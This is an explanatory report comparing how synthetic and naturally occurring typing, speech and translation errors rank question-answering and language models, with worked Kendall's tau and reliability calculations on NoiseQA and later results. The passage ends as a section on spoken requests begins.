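# Do synthetic typo benchmarks rank language models the same way as benchmarks built from real errors?

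## Natural and synthetic errors, and how to compare two rankings

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers score language models to compare them. Most benchmarks for question answering, translation and search consist of clean, edited text, but users mistype, misspell and speak unclearly. To measure how these errors affect performance, researchers run the same models on a noisy version of the test. They either collect mistakes that people really made or use a program to add errors to the clean text.

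Synthetic and natural errors look different. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) took the question "What has a Lama determined to do?" from a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Their program, which replaces letters with those on neighbouring keys, turned it into "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?" A person who retyped the question produced "WHat has a Lama determied to do?" The program changed three of the seven words, including the name that a system needs to find the right sentence in the passage. The person typed the name correctly but made errors in two other words, leaving an n out of "determined" and probably holding the shift key too long in "What".

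Suppose a company wants to choose one of several models for its help page. Ravichander and colleagues warn that the model with the best score on clean text may not be the best one for noisy input, so the company also needs a noisy test. A program can generate typos at almost no cost, while collecting real ones requires annotators' time or access to users' logs. If both kinds of test rank the models in the same order, the synthetic test is enough to choose a model. Otherwise the company may pay for a model that handles synthetic typos like "Lsma" well but has no advantage on real ones like "determied". A researcher who wants to report how robust a model is, or whether a new training method helps, needs more than the correct ranking, because those claims are about how much each model's score drops on noisy text.

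### From generated edits to text from real use

Between the two mistyped Lama questions lies a range of intermediate cases, and researchers disagree about where "natural" begins.

The most artificial errors are generated edits. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) defines four of them and illustrates each on the word "noise". Swapping two adjacent letters gives "nosie", shuffling everything except the first and last letters gives "nisoe", shuffling the whole word gives "iones", and replacing one letter with an adjacent key gives "noide". Some of these edits are much more plausible than others, since fast typists produce "nosie" but hardly anyone types "iones" by accident.

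Later generators use what is known about how people type. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built one called MulTypo, which uses each language's keyboard layout to find neighbouring keys and transposes two letters only if different hands type them. It picks long words more often than short ones and skips numbers. The researchers showed people 15 English sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a program with the same four operations but no knowledge of keyboards. On average, people judged 10 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. These errors are still synthetic, since a program decides where they fall and how many there are.

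Another method uses a program to insert misspellings that people made in other texts. Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of sentences with real mistakes and their translations, so they built a table of misspelled words from Wikipedia's edit history (for French), from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing (for German) and from essays by non-native writers (for Czech). Their program replaced every word in the test text that had a misspelling in the table, choosing at random if there were several. The table covered 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. The misspellings are real, but they were made in different sentences, and people don't write text with at least 40% of the words misspelled.

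Belinkov and Bisk call this noise natural. Ravichander and colleagues used the same technique with a list of common misspellings from Wikipedia, filtered to 1,742 misspellings of 1,489 words, but they call the result synthetic because the errors no longer appear in their original context. Comparing the two papers by label alone therefore means comparing different kinds of noise.

Text retyped by annotators is closer to real use. *NoiseQA* had three people retype English questions while looking at the original but not at their own typing, so that they could not correct themselves. About half of the questions (51.6%) ended up with at least one character changed, and a quarter (25.7%) with two or more. These are real typing errors, but someone who can see the name "Lama" while copying it cannot misspell it out of ignorance, and Ravichander and colleagues chose the set-up partly to keep such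 errors out. The design also prevents people from noticing and fixing their typos, which they do constantly in ordinary typing.

The most natural errors are found in text from real use, such as queries in a search engine's log, essays by people with dyslexia, and requests that a speech recogniser mistranscribed. This text usually comes without a corrected version, so to measure how much the errors affect a model's performance, someone has to work out what the writer meant and write one. A careless correction can change the question as well as the spelling.

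In the strict sense, natural errors are errors that people or deployed systems made while producing the text under test and that remain where they occurred. Errors in retyped questions and in text from real use qualify, but generated edits do not. Human misspellings inserted into other text are best treated as a separate category, because their form is natural but their placement is synthetic.

### What a perturbation toolkit does

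A perturbation toolkit, such as TextAttack or nlpaug, is software that applies synthetic errors to any dataset. The user chooses the types of error, the error rate and a random seed, and the toolkit produces a copy of the test set with errors added and the reference answers unchanged.

Programs that generate synthetic typos insert, delete, swap or substitute characters, often replacing a character only with one from a neighbouring key. Many toolkits also look up common misspellings in a dictionary. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) combined all of these methods in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*. For a word such as "committee", their program either made a random character edit, substituted a neighbouring key ("comnittee") or looked up a common misspelling ("comittee").

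Toolkits define the error rate in different units. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas transformed each word with probability 0.2. If the draws are independent, about a quarter of six-word queries in a "noisy" test set would contain no errors (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26, computed here). *NoiseQA*'s keyboard program used 0.25 per word. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how typos and other changes travel through the layers of language models, defines its random character noise per character. At a rate of 5% per character, 23% of five-letter words and 40% of ten-letter words contain an error. That is roughly equivalent to a word-level rate of 25%, but it alters long words more often, and these tend to carry the content.

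The random seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, so reusing a seed repeats the same draws. *How Perturbations Propagate* uses a fixed seed to select 300 passages and tests every model on those passages under every type of noise. A seed can also fix the edits. Changing it then produces a second noisy version of the same test, which makes it easy to check how much a result depends on which letters were changed. With natural errors, getting a second version requires the typists to type the text again.

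Researchers like these tools because they work on any dataset that already has answers, so no one has to label anything. Each noisy item has a clean original to compare it with, and the user can raise the error rate and measure how far scores fall, which isn't possible with real queries. Often there is also no alternative. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas wanted a large set of mistyped questions for passage search, found that none existed, and simulated one. Ravichander and colleagues advise dataset designers to obtain natural errors whenever they can, and accept carefully built synthetic ones where collection is too difficult. Researchers also test current language models this way. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), for example, uses nlpaug to add typos and simulated scanning errors to students' answers before a language model marks them.

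Toolkits usually place errors at random, but placement can greatly affect how much a system's performance drops. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested a dense retriever, which turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the query's. On clean questions, the plain version put a passage containing the answer among its top five 67.3% of the time. This fell to 49.5% with typos in random words, and to 38.9% when the researchers kept the same typo probability but confined the typos to the stretches of words that a question shares with the right passage, mostly names. The drop from the clean score grew from 17.8 to 28.4 points (computed here from their table), although the operations and the nominal rate were unchanged. People do not place their errors at random either, so a toolkit with the right error rate but the wrong placement can still misstate the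 loss.

### Score rankings, drop rankings and Kendall's tau

Each model in such a study has a clean score on the original text and a noisy score on the text with errors. The drop is the clean score minus the noisy score. The score ranking orders the models by noisy score, and the drop ranking orders them by drop.

A drop in score can be absolute (in points) or relative (as a share of the original score), and the two measures can rank models differently. A model that falls from 90 to 81 loses 9 points, or 10% of its score, while one that falls from 50 to 42 loses only 8 points, but 16% of its score. A very weak model can also look stable because its score has little room to fall. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, give this as part of the reason GPT-4.1 looked stable on one very hard benchmark, where it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly.

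To compare two rankings of the same models, statisticians often use Kendall's tau, after Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them have the same order in both rankings and D have opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

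The value is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if agreements and disagreements are equal in number. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts toward neither C nor D. Software such as the scientific computing library SciPy by default computes a variant called tau-b, which also adjusts the denominator for ties. Without ties, the two versions give the same number.

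An invented example with three models shows why the two rankings need separate treatment.

| Model | Clean score | Synthetic errors: score | Synthetic errors: drop | Natural errors: score | Natural errors: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 88 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 74 | 6 | 75 | 5 |
| C | 70 | 68 | 2 | 62 | 8 |

By score, both tests rank A ahead of B and B ahead of C. All three pairs agree, so tau is (3 − 0)/3 = 1. By drop, A loses the most and C the least on the synthetic test, and the order is reversed on the natural test. All three pairs disagree, so tau is (0 − 3)/3 = −1. The order also reverses when the drops are relative.

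A buyer can use either test here, since A scores highest on both. But a researcher using the synthetic test would conclude that A, the strongest model, is also the most fragile and work on making it sturdier. Users' real typos barely affect A and hurt C the most. The average drops don't reveal this difference, since they are similar at 6 points on the synthetic test and 5 on the natural one. A paper that reports "the rankings agree" may therefore be right about scores without having any evidence about robustness.

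### Three traps

**Models of very different ability keep their order under almost any mild noise.** A's lead over B on noisy text equals its lead on clean text minus the difference between their drops. In the example, A leads B by 10 points on clean text. Its lead shrinks to 6 on the synthetic test, where it loses 4 points more than B, and grows to 13 on the natural test, where it loses 3 points less. The two models swap order only if the difference in drops exceeds the difference in clean scores, which rarely happens when the models are ten points apart and the noise lowers scores by about five.

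Agreement between score rankings is therefore easy to get, even between benchmarks that test quite different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found model rankings so consistent across benchmarks that it built a single index of capability on them. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared seven general benchmarks in pairs, using 20 randomly chosen models for each pair. Most values of Kendall's tau were above 0.6, and the highest was 0.87. Agreement was lower among models close in rank, which are the ones a buyer has trouble choosing between, and the top three models were almost never the same from one benchmark to another.

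So it is better to compare the tau between synthetic and natural scores with the tau between *clean* and natural scores than with zero. If the clean test already predicts the natural order perfectly, as in the invented example, the synthetic test adds nothing to the prediction, however high its own tau is.

Some comparisons avoid this problem because the models perform about equally well on clean text. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested a plain retriever and three versions of it trained in different ways to resist typos. On clean questions, all four scored between 66.3 and 67.5. With random typos, their scores ranged from 49.5 to 62.1, and the plain version, second best on clean text, came last. Kendall's tau between the clean and noisy rankings is only 0.33 (computed here from their table). Ranking models like these by their scores on noisy text is nearly the same as ranking them by how much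 their scores drop, so agreement with a ranking based on real errors would be informative.

**With few models, full agreement can be chance.** Kendall judged a tau by comparing it with the values that all possible rankings would give. Four models can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so if one test ordered them at random, it would match the other with probability 1 in 24, or about 4%. The probability is 1 in 6 for three models and 1 in 120 for five. Near-agreement is much more likely. If two tests of four models disagree about only one pair, tau is still 0.67, and a random order would do at least that well with probability 4 in 24, or 1 in 6.

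A two-sided test on four models also cannot reach statistical significance at the customary 5% level. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and the test counts full reversal as just as extreme as perfect agreement, so its smallest possible p-value is 2 in 24, or about 8%.

This calculation assumes that any order is equally likely, so it fits drop rankings better than score rankings. The assumption is a sensible starting point for which of four models loses most to typos, but not for their scores, because everybody already expected the strong models to come out ahead. An exact match between two score rankings of four models may therefore be unsurprising, even though its probability under this assumption is only 1 in 24.

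The agreement between two benchmarks also varies with the choice of models. Perlitz and colleagues drew random subsets of models and recomputed the agreement for each. With small subsets, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25, so a study that reported 0.6 might have reported 0.35 or 0.85 with different models. They recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of quality. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which compares rankings of AI agents across benchmarks, treats its uncertainty intervals as exploratory where it has only six or seven models.

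Even with a dozen models, the correlation between two rankings can depend heavily on a few test cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compares how models rank on a benchmark of predictions about changes in companies with how they rank on real changes, much like comparing synthetic and natural typos. Across 12 models, the Spearman rank correlation, a measure related to Kendall's, was 0.92. A test that shuffled the models' scores 10,000 times gave a p-value of 0.0002, so the agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet leaving out two of the real cases, both about American banks, lowered the correlation to 0.73. One model also ranked second on the benchmark but fifth on real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place had almost the same score.

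**Small test sets measure drops in accuracy much less precisely than accuracy itself.** A drop is the difference between two measurements, and typos turn some wrong answers right as well as some right answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw such two-way changes on a large scale when they placed long stretches of meaningless words before questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on one benchmark did not change, but its accuracy on individual questions shifted by an average of 4.3 points after correction for sampling noise, up for some and down for others. The questions that shifted for GPT-4.1 had almost no relation to those that shifted for other models.

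Flips in both directions make a small drop hard to measure. Take a test of 1,000 questions on which typos spoil 5% of a model's answers and happen to repair 3%. The drop is 2 points, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.03 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 points. A second model with a true drop of 3 points could easily come out ahead of the first. With 200 questions the standard error is 2 points, as large as the drop itself.

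Psychologists have a measure for this. The reliability of a test, in the sense that matters for rankings, is the share of the variation in observed results that reflects real differences between those tested:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of measurement error}}$$

Suppose the models' true scores average 80 points with a standard deviation of 8, and their true drops have a standard deviation of 1 point. On the test with 1,000 questions, the reliability is then about 0.98 for the scores and 0.56 for the drops. On 200 questions, it is still 0.89 for the scores but only 0.20 for the drops, so the same test can rank models well by score and little better than chance by drop.

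Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, described the same problem in people. In the Stroop task, participants name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and nearly everyone is slower when the word names a different colour. The effect replicates reliably, but it is hard to rank people by it because it is about equally large in everyone. Reliability falls as the differences between individuals shrink, even if the measurement error stays the same. Similarly, it takes little data to show that typos hurt language models on average, and a lot more to show which model they hurt most. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, a meta-analysis of tasks like Stroop, notes that difference scores are typically less reliable than the two measurements that go into them. The problem is worst when those two measurements are highly correlated,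 as clean and noisy scores are.

Low reliability puts a ceiling on agreement. In classical test theory, if the true values on two tests correlate at r, the correlation one should expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Since the true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed one cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Say a large synthetic test measures drops with a reliability of 0.9, and a small natural test with 0.4. The ceiling is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A study that finds a correlation of 0.6 between the drops on these two tests has found all the agreement there was to find. (By luck a particular sample can land above the ceiling, especially with few models.)

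The formula applies to ordinary correlation, and Kendall's tau is usually lower. If both sets of drops follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a tau of about 0.41. Perlitz and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, with ordinary correlations between benchmarks about 0.2 higher than the taus for the same pairs. In this case, two tests that measure exactly the same thing could produce drop rankings with a tau of only 0.4.

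Researchers can check for this before comparing rankings by splitting the natural test into two random halves, calculating the drops on each half and correlating them. If the halves correlate poorly, the whole test is unlikely to correlate well with a synthetic one. A reliability of 0.4 for the whole test corresponds to a correlation of only 0.25 between its halves. Adding questions makes the ranking more reliable. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, includes a proof that the expected disagreement between two independent benchmarks of equal size shrinks exponentially as they grow, at a rate that depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. In a drop ranking, that pair is often very close. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, raising reliability from 0.4 to 0.9 takes 13.5 times as many questions of the same kind, so a set of 1,000 retyped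 questions would have to grow to 13,500.

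## Question answering with typed, spoken and translated questions

The best-known evidence that synthetic and natural errors rank models alike comes from *NoiseQA*. Ravichander and colleagues tested four question-answering models on seven versions of the same 1,190 questions. One version was clean, and the other six contained the errors that arise when people type a question, speak it or put it through a translation system, with a synthetic and a natural version for each type of error. The models ranked in the same order on all six noisy versions, and the researchers concluded that synthetic sets "could act as a proxy for model selection".

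The four models are now outdated. BiDAF (2017) is a neural network that compares the words of a question with those of a passage, and BiDAF-ELMo (2018) adds word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. BERT and RoBERTa (both 2019) are early Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and RoBERTa is essentially BERT with better pre-training. All four answer a question by selecting a stretch of text from the passage and cannot write their own answers.

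### Building the six noisy sets

The questions come from SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Ravichander and colleagues chose a subset that professionals had already translated into ten languages. They added errors only to the questions, because users type the questions but don't write the passages.

The neighbouring-key program described earlier produced the synthetic keyboard set. It altered about a quarter of the words and used only neighbours in the same row of keys. Three annotators produced the natural set by retyping questions without seeing what they typed.

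Google's text-to-speech system generated the synthetic speech from the questions in an American voice. For the natural speech, two Indian speakers and one Russian read the questions aloud. Google's speech recogniser transcribed both sets.

For the synthetic set, an open-source system translated each question into German and back. For the natural set, Google's commercial system translated the professional translators' German into English. The two sets therefore differ both in where the German came from and in which system translated it into English.

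The natural speech and translation errors count as natural because deployed systems made them while processing human input. But people were reading out or translating somebody else's questions, so these sets contain none of the hesitation or rephrasing of someone who wants to know the answer.

The six sets contain very different amounts of error. The word error rate is the number of words one must substitute, insert or delete to get back to the original question, divided by the number of words in the original.

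| Interface | Word error rate, synthetic | Word error rate, natural |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| Speech | 16.6% | 30.7% |
| Translation | 29.4% | 43.3% |

The synthetic keyboard set has about three times as many errors as the natural one, while the synthetic speech and translation sets have fewer errors than their natural counterparts. Ravichander and colleagues explain that they chose the typo rate but could not adjust the speech and translation systems. A synthetic voice also articulates more clearly than people do, which makes its speech easier to recognise.

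### Scores agree, drops agree less

The main measure is F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. These are the scores that Ravichander and colleagues report:

| Model | Clean | Keyboard, synthetic | Keyboard, natural | Speech, synthetic | Speech, natural | Translation, synthetic | Translation, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 57.78 | 68.33 | 66.39 | 57.64 | 68.01 | 66.90 |
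| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.38 | 63.80 | 73.32 | 70.30 | 62.49 | 70.05 | 71.06 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 73.64 | 81.84 | 77.02 | 67.13 | 79.08 | 79.98 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 76.97 | 83.37 | 81.38 | 73.61 | 80.93 | 82.13 |

RoBERTa ranks first in every noisy column, followed by BERT, BiDAF-ELMo and BiDAF. Kendall's tau between the synthetic and natural rankings is therefore 1 for all three interfaces (computed here), so the paper's statement that the rankings are consistent is correct.

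Subtracting each noisy score from the clean one gives the drops (computed here from the same table):

| Drop in F1 | Keyboard, synthetic | Keyboard, natural | Speech, synthetic | Speech, natural | Translation, synthetic | Translation, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 14.18 | 3.63 | 5.57 | 14.32 | 3.95 | 5.06 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 11.58 | 2.06 | 5.08 | 12.89 | 5.33 | 4.32 |
| BERT | 11.02 | 2.82 | 7.64 | 17.53 | 5.58 | 4.68 |
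| RoBERTa | 7.45 | 1.05 | 3.04 | 10.81 | 3.49 | 2.29 |
| Mean | 11.06 | 2.39 | 5.33 | 13.89 | 4.59 | 4.09 |

When models are ranked by how much their scores drop, tau between the synthetic and real rankings is 0.67 for keyboard errors, 1 for speech and 0.33 for translation (computed here). Relative drops give the same values. On the keyboard sets, BiDAF-ELMo's score drops slightly more than BERT's with synthetic typos and slightly less with real ones. On the translation sets, BiDAF has the second-smallest drop with synthetic errors and the largest with real ones.

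Much of the remaining agreement comes from RoBERTa, which loses least on all six sets. Among the other three models, tau is 0.33 for the keyboard, 1 for speech and −0.33 for translation.

The drop rankings also depend on the scoring rule, so they can't support fine distinctions between models. Ravichander and colleagues also report exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer. By that measure the score rankings still agree perfectly, but the taus for drops become 0.33 for the keyboard, 0.67 for speech and 0.33 for translation (computed here).

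### Testing the claim about model selection

Four of the six pairs of models were at least nine F1 points apart on clean questions. The largest drop on the natural keyboard set was 3.63 points, so the order of these pairs could not have reversed unless real typos had improved the weaker model's score. BiDAF and BiDAF-ELMo were 3.42 points apart, almost as much as the largest drop, so their order was also unlikely to change. Only BERT and RoBERTa, 0.24 points apart, were close enough for a small difference in their drops to reverse their order.

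The clean ranking therefore already has a tau of 0.67 with each natural ranking. The synthetic rankings change the order of only one pair of models, which raises tau to 1.

Speech was a harder test because scores dropped enough to bring the models closer together, though their overall order stayed the same. BERT's lead over BiDAF-ELMo shrank from 9.3 points on clean questions to 4.6 on natural speech.

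The ranking was less stable for individual speakers. Four people read the same sample of 100 questions, and for three of them BiDAF scored higher than BiDAF-ELMo, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. BiDAF-ELMo scored higher with all eight synthetic voices, which covered four accents and two gender settings. A sample of 100 questions is too small to show that the reversals are real, but the synthetic results alone would not have suggested that the order might vary.

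The one pair whose keyboard drops change places, BERT and BiDAF-ELMo, is also too close to call. On the natural set their drops differ by 0.76 points. Suppose, treating answers as simply right or wrong, that real typos spoil 5% of each model's answers and repair 2%. The formula from the previous section then gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for one drop. The standard error of the difference between two such drops is about 1.1 points if typos affect the two models' answers independently. Even if typos never repaired an answer, it would be about 0.6. (It would be smaller if the same typos upset both models.)

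On the synthetic set, the two models' drops differ by 0.56 points, and the same reasoning gives a standard error of at least 1.3. The paper also gives two F1 scores for BERT on synthetic typos, 73.64 in its main results and 74.43 in an appendix, and these differ by more than the two models' drops do. So the keyboard tau of 0.67 is compatible with full agreement, and also with considerably less.

### BERT and RoBERTa

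The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is the strongest evidence for synthetic tests in the study. BERT had a negligible lead on the clean questions, but RoBERTa was ahead on every noisy set:

| RoBERTa's lead over BERT in F1 (computed here) | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 3.33 | 1.53 |
| Speech | 4.36 | 6.48 |
| Translation | 1.85 | 2.15 |

In the additional experiments, RoBERTa also beat BERT on questions spoken by each of the eight synthetic voices and four human speakers, and on questions translated from each of the ten languages. These results are not independent, since they reuse the same questions and the same two trained models, but they make it unlikely that RoBERTa's lead depended on which errors happened to be sampled. Someone choosing between the two models would have chosen correctly with any of the synthetic sets.

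A larger clean test would also have separated BERT from RoBERTa. On SQuAD's full development set of about 10,000 questions, BERT scored 88.75 and RoBERTa 89.93, and all four models ranked in the same order as on the natural sets. The tie between BERT and RoBERTa on the 1,190 questions may therefore be partly due to the small sample. RoBERTa's lead on spoken questions is far larger than the 1.2-point gap on the full set, so the noisy sets do reveal an advantage in robustness. Its lead on real typos is 1.5 points, which is hardly different from that gap.

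### Choosing among versions of one model

Buyers and researchers often choose between systems that are much more alike than BiDAF and BERT. An appendix to *NoiseQA* gives scores for seven versions of BERT on all six noisy sets, which allows a check on such systems. One version is the plain model. Two first try to repair the question by replacing words that don't occur in the passage with similar-looking words that do. The other four were trained with synthetic errors (typing, speech, translation or all three).

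On the keyboard sets, tau between the synthetic and natural score rankings of these seven systems is 0 (computed here). The rankings agree on the order of ten pairs of systems and disagree on ten, and one pair is tied. The clean ranking predicts the natural one better, with a tau of 0.48.

Most of the disagreements involve differences of under a point, but one is large enough to matter to someone choosing a model. The version trained on all three kinds of error beats plain BERT by 3.2 points on synthetic typos but loses to it by 3.3 points on real ones. It also scores 4 points lower than plain BERT on clean questions. The synthetic typos are so dense that handling them better outweighs this loss of general ability, but real typos are too sparse for the gain to make up for the loss.

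This is a demanding case for the synthetic test because the researchers trained and tuned some of the versions on synthetic errors. Such cases are common, since developers often use the benchmark they have to improve a system.

For speech, the synthetic test does better. Tau between the synthetic and natural rankings of the seven versions is 0.52, compared with −0.33 between clean and natural. For translation the values are −0.05 and −0.62, but the natural scores span only 1.1 points, so there is little to rank. (All four values are computed here. They are approximate, because one row of the table has identical entries for synthetic speech and synthetic translation, probably a misprint.)

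### Why the losses differ in size

Keyboard errors lower scores by an average of 11.1 points on the synthetic set and 2.4 on the natural one. Ravichander and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of errors. On their figures, the synthetic set has 3.2 times as many wrong words, but the drop is 4.6 times as large (both ratios are this report's calculations). If losses grew in proportion to the error rate, the natural typos would lower scores by about 7.7 points at the synthetic rate, leaving 3.4 points of the synthetic drop unexplained.

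Accuracy probably does not fall in proportion to the share of mistyped words. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) raised that share in steps from 6% to 100% for two open language models on three benchmarks. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained a typo, then fell. If the older models behave similarly, the natural keyboard set, at 7%, is in the range where accuracy stays flat, and the synthetic set, at 24%, is in the range where it falls.

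That would explain the remaining difference in size. It would also make it hard to rank models by their natural drops, since a test on the flat part of the curve barely separates robust models from fragile ones.

The errors are also spread differently over the questions. In the retyped set, 48.4% of the questions are identical to the originals, so they cannot contribute to the drop in score. The drop averages about 4.6 points over the questions that did change (computed here). In the synthetic set, a ten-word question has only a 6% chance of containing no typos.

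For speech, the imbalance is reversed. The natural set has 1.8 times the word error rate of the synthetic set, and its average drop in score is 2.6 times as large. A team relying on the synthetic voice would have expected to lose 5 points but would have lost 14 on natural speech.

For translated questions, the natural set has a higher word error rate than the synthetic set but a slightly smaller average drop in performance. Word error rate predicts the drop poorly here because it counts harmless rewording as error. For example, the synthetic translation changed "determined to do" to "decided to do" without changing the question's meaning.

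Synthetic translation through German overstates the loss for German speakers but understates it for users as a whole. Averaged over all ten languages, BERT loses 7.8 points on natural translations and RoBERTa loses 5.4, compared with 5.6 and 3.5 on the synthetic set (averages computed here). BERT loses 13.6 points on questions translated from Thai.

Unlike the other two generators, a keyboard program could easily have matched the natural error rate. Ravichander and colleagues describe the rate as a design decision, set either to imitate expected typing or to serve as a stress test. They did not report results for a synthetic set at 7%, so their data cannot separate the effect of more typos from the effect of different ones.

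### Which words and which errors

The researchers tested typo placement separately, using BERT and three more synthetic sets. F1 fell by 6.7 points when they put typos in all the function words, defined as conjunctions, pronouns and articles, and by 11.7 points when they put them in all the content words, defined as nouns and adjectives. Placement therefore changes the drop in F1 considerably, but the comparison doesn't hold the number of typos constant, since a question may have more words of one class than the other.

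Typos in a random quarter of all words lowered BERT's score by 11.0 points, almost as much as typos in every noun and adjective did, so typos in other words, such as verbs, must lower it too.

For the third set, a program inserted human misspellings from Wikipedia's list into 2,716 questions that contained at least one commonly misspelled word. BERT scored 78.6. The paper reports this as a drop of 6.1 points and describes it as closer to what real users would experience. The size of the drop is uncertain because 6.1 points is the difference from BERT's clean score on the set of 1,190 questions. The 2,716 questions cannot all come from that smaller set, and BERT scores higher on the full development set.

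The synthetic keyboard errors also differ in type from real typing errors. Ravichander and colleagues examined 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a site where people posted questions in their own words, and found 124 unintended errors. They judged that 31 of these came from typing rather than from the writer's beliefs about spelling. Most of the 31 were missing letters (10), swapped adjacent letters (9) or extra letters (5). Just one replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, which is the only kind of error in the synthetic keyboard set.

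The two speech sets, by contrast, share a lack of punctuation, which speech recognisers usually leave out. Removing only the punctuation from the clean questions lowers BERT's F1 by 5.1 points, two-thirds of its loss on synthetic speech. Adding a question mark to the end of each naturally spoken question recovers 6.5 points. BERT has the largest drop on both speech sets, and its dependence on punctuation is a likely reason. The perfect tau for speech drops may therefore be due more to the missing punctuation than to how well a synthetic voice imitates human speech.

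### Later models on the same sets

Two later studies ran newer models on both halves of the data, although neither asked whether the rankings agree. Su, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning*, tested two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. They trained each in the ordinary way and with xTune, a method meant to make models more robust. Their paper also gives scores on the clean English questions, so the full comparison is possible for these four systems. (It also covers systems that keep learning from the test questions, but these become different models on each set and cannot enter the same ranking.)

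| F1 | Clean | Keyboard, synthetic | Keyboard, natural | Speech, synthetic | Speech, natural | Translation, synthetic | Translation, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.73 | 76.29 | 82.41 | 79.95 | 70.79 | 79.66 | 80.56 |
| Base with xTune | 85.14 | 80.02 | 84.59 | 82.62 | 75.16 | 81.83 | 82.20 |
| Large | 86.96 | 84.66 | 85.86 | 72.47 | 64.62 | 82.60 | 84.63 |
| Large with xTune | 88.96 | 87.36 | 88.12 | 75.83 | 66.78 | 86.32 | 86.72 |

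Again, the models rank in the same order by synthetic and natural scores for all three interfaces (computed here). For typing and translation this agreement is uninformative, because the models also rank in that order on clean questions.

On spoken questions, by contrast, both large models rank below both base models on the synthetic and natural sets, and tau between the clean and natural rankings is −0.33. The model with the highest clean score came third on human speech, while the one with the highest synthetic-speech score came first. This is better evidence for synthetic tests than any result from the original four models.

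The cause may again be formatting. When Su and colleagues adapted the large model to the unlabelled speech questions, its F1 rose by more than 10 points on both sets, which suggests that the questions still contained much of the information needed to answer them.

Ranking the systems by how many points they lose gives the same pattern as before, with taus of 0.33 for typed questions, 1 for spoken questions and 0.33 for translated questions (computed here). On real typos, the four systems lose between 0.55 and 1.32 points, so their order by drop is mostly noise.

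Ye, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation*, compare systems whose scores are closer together. They trained the large XLM-RoBERTa in seven ways and report one average over the three synthetic sets and one over the three natural sets. Six of the seven versions are within 1.5 points of each other on both averages.

Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.71 by F1 and 0.90 by exact match (computed here). Seven systems ranked at random would reach 0.71 or more only 1.5% of the time. Without the two best systems, tau by F1 falls to 0.4. The scores are also averaged across interfaces, so they don't show whether testing with synthetic typos in particular ranks such systems correctly.

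Other work covers only part of the comparison. *HeySQuAD* (Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues, 2023) compares machine and human voices but not typing. *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2021) uses only the natural sets from *NoiseQA*. *Beware of Model Collapse!* (Su et al., 2023) applies test-time adaptation to BLOOM, an open generative model from 2022.

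Nobody appears to have repeated the paired test with current large language models. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models, but only on generated typos. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) also relies on simulated typing and speech errors. Hu and colleagues tested five open models on generated typing and speech errors, and acknowledge that their simulated speech lacks the mistakes a speech recogniser makes with real speakers. They write that researchers need recordings of people to measure those mistakes.

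## Spoken requests: simulated recognition errors against human voices

In many tests of spoken requests, a program, not a person, reads each written request aloud, and a speech recogniser transcribes the audio. *NoiseQA*'s synthetic speech set was made this way. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, did the same with requests for trains and hotels, and their recogniser turned "Leicester" into "lester" and "for 3 people" into "free people".

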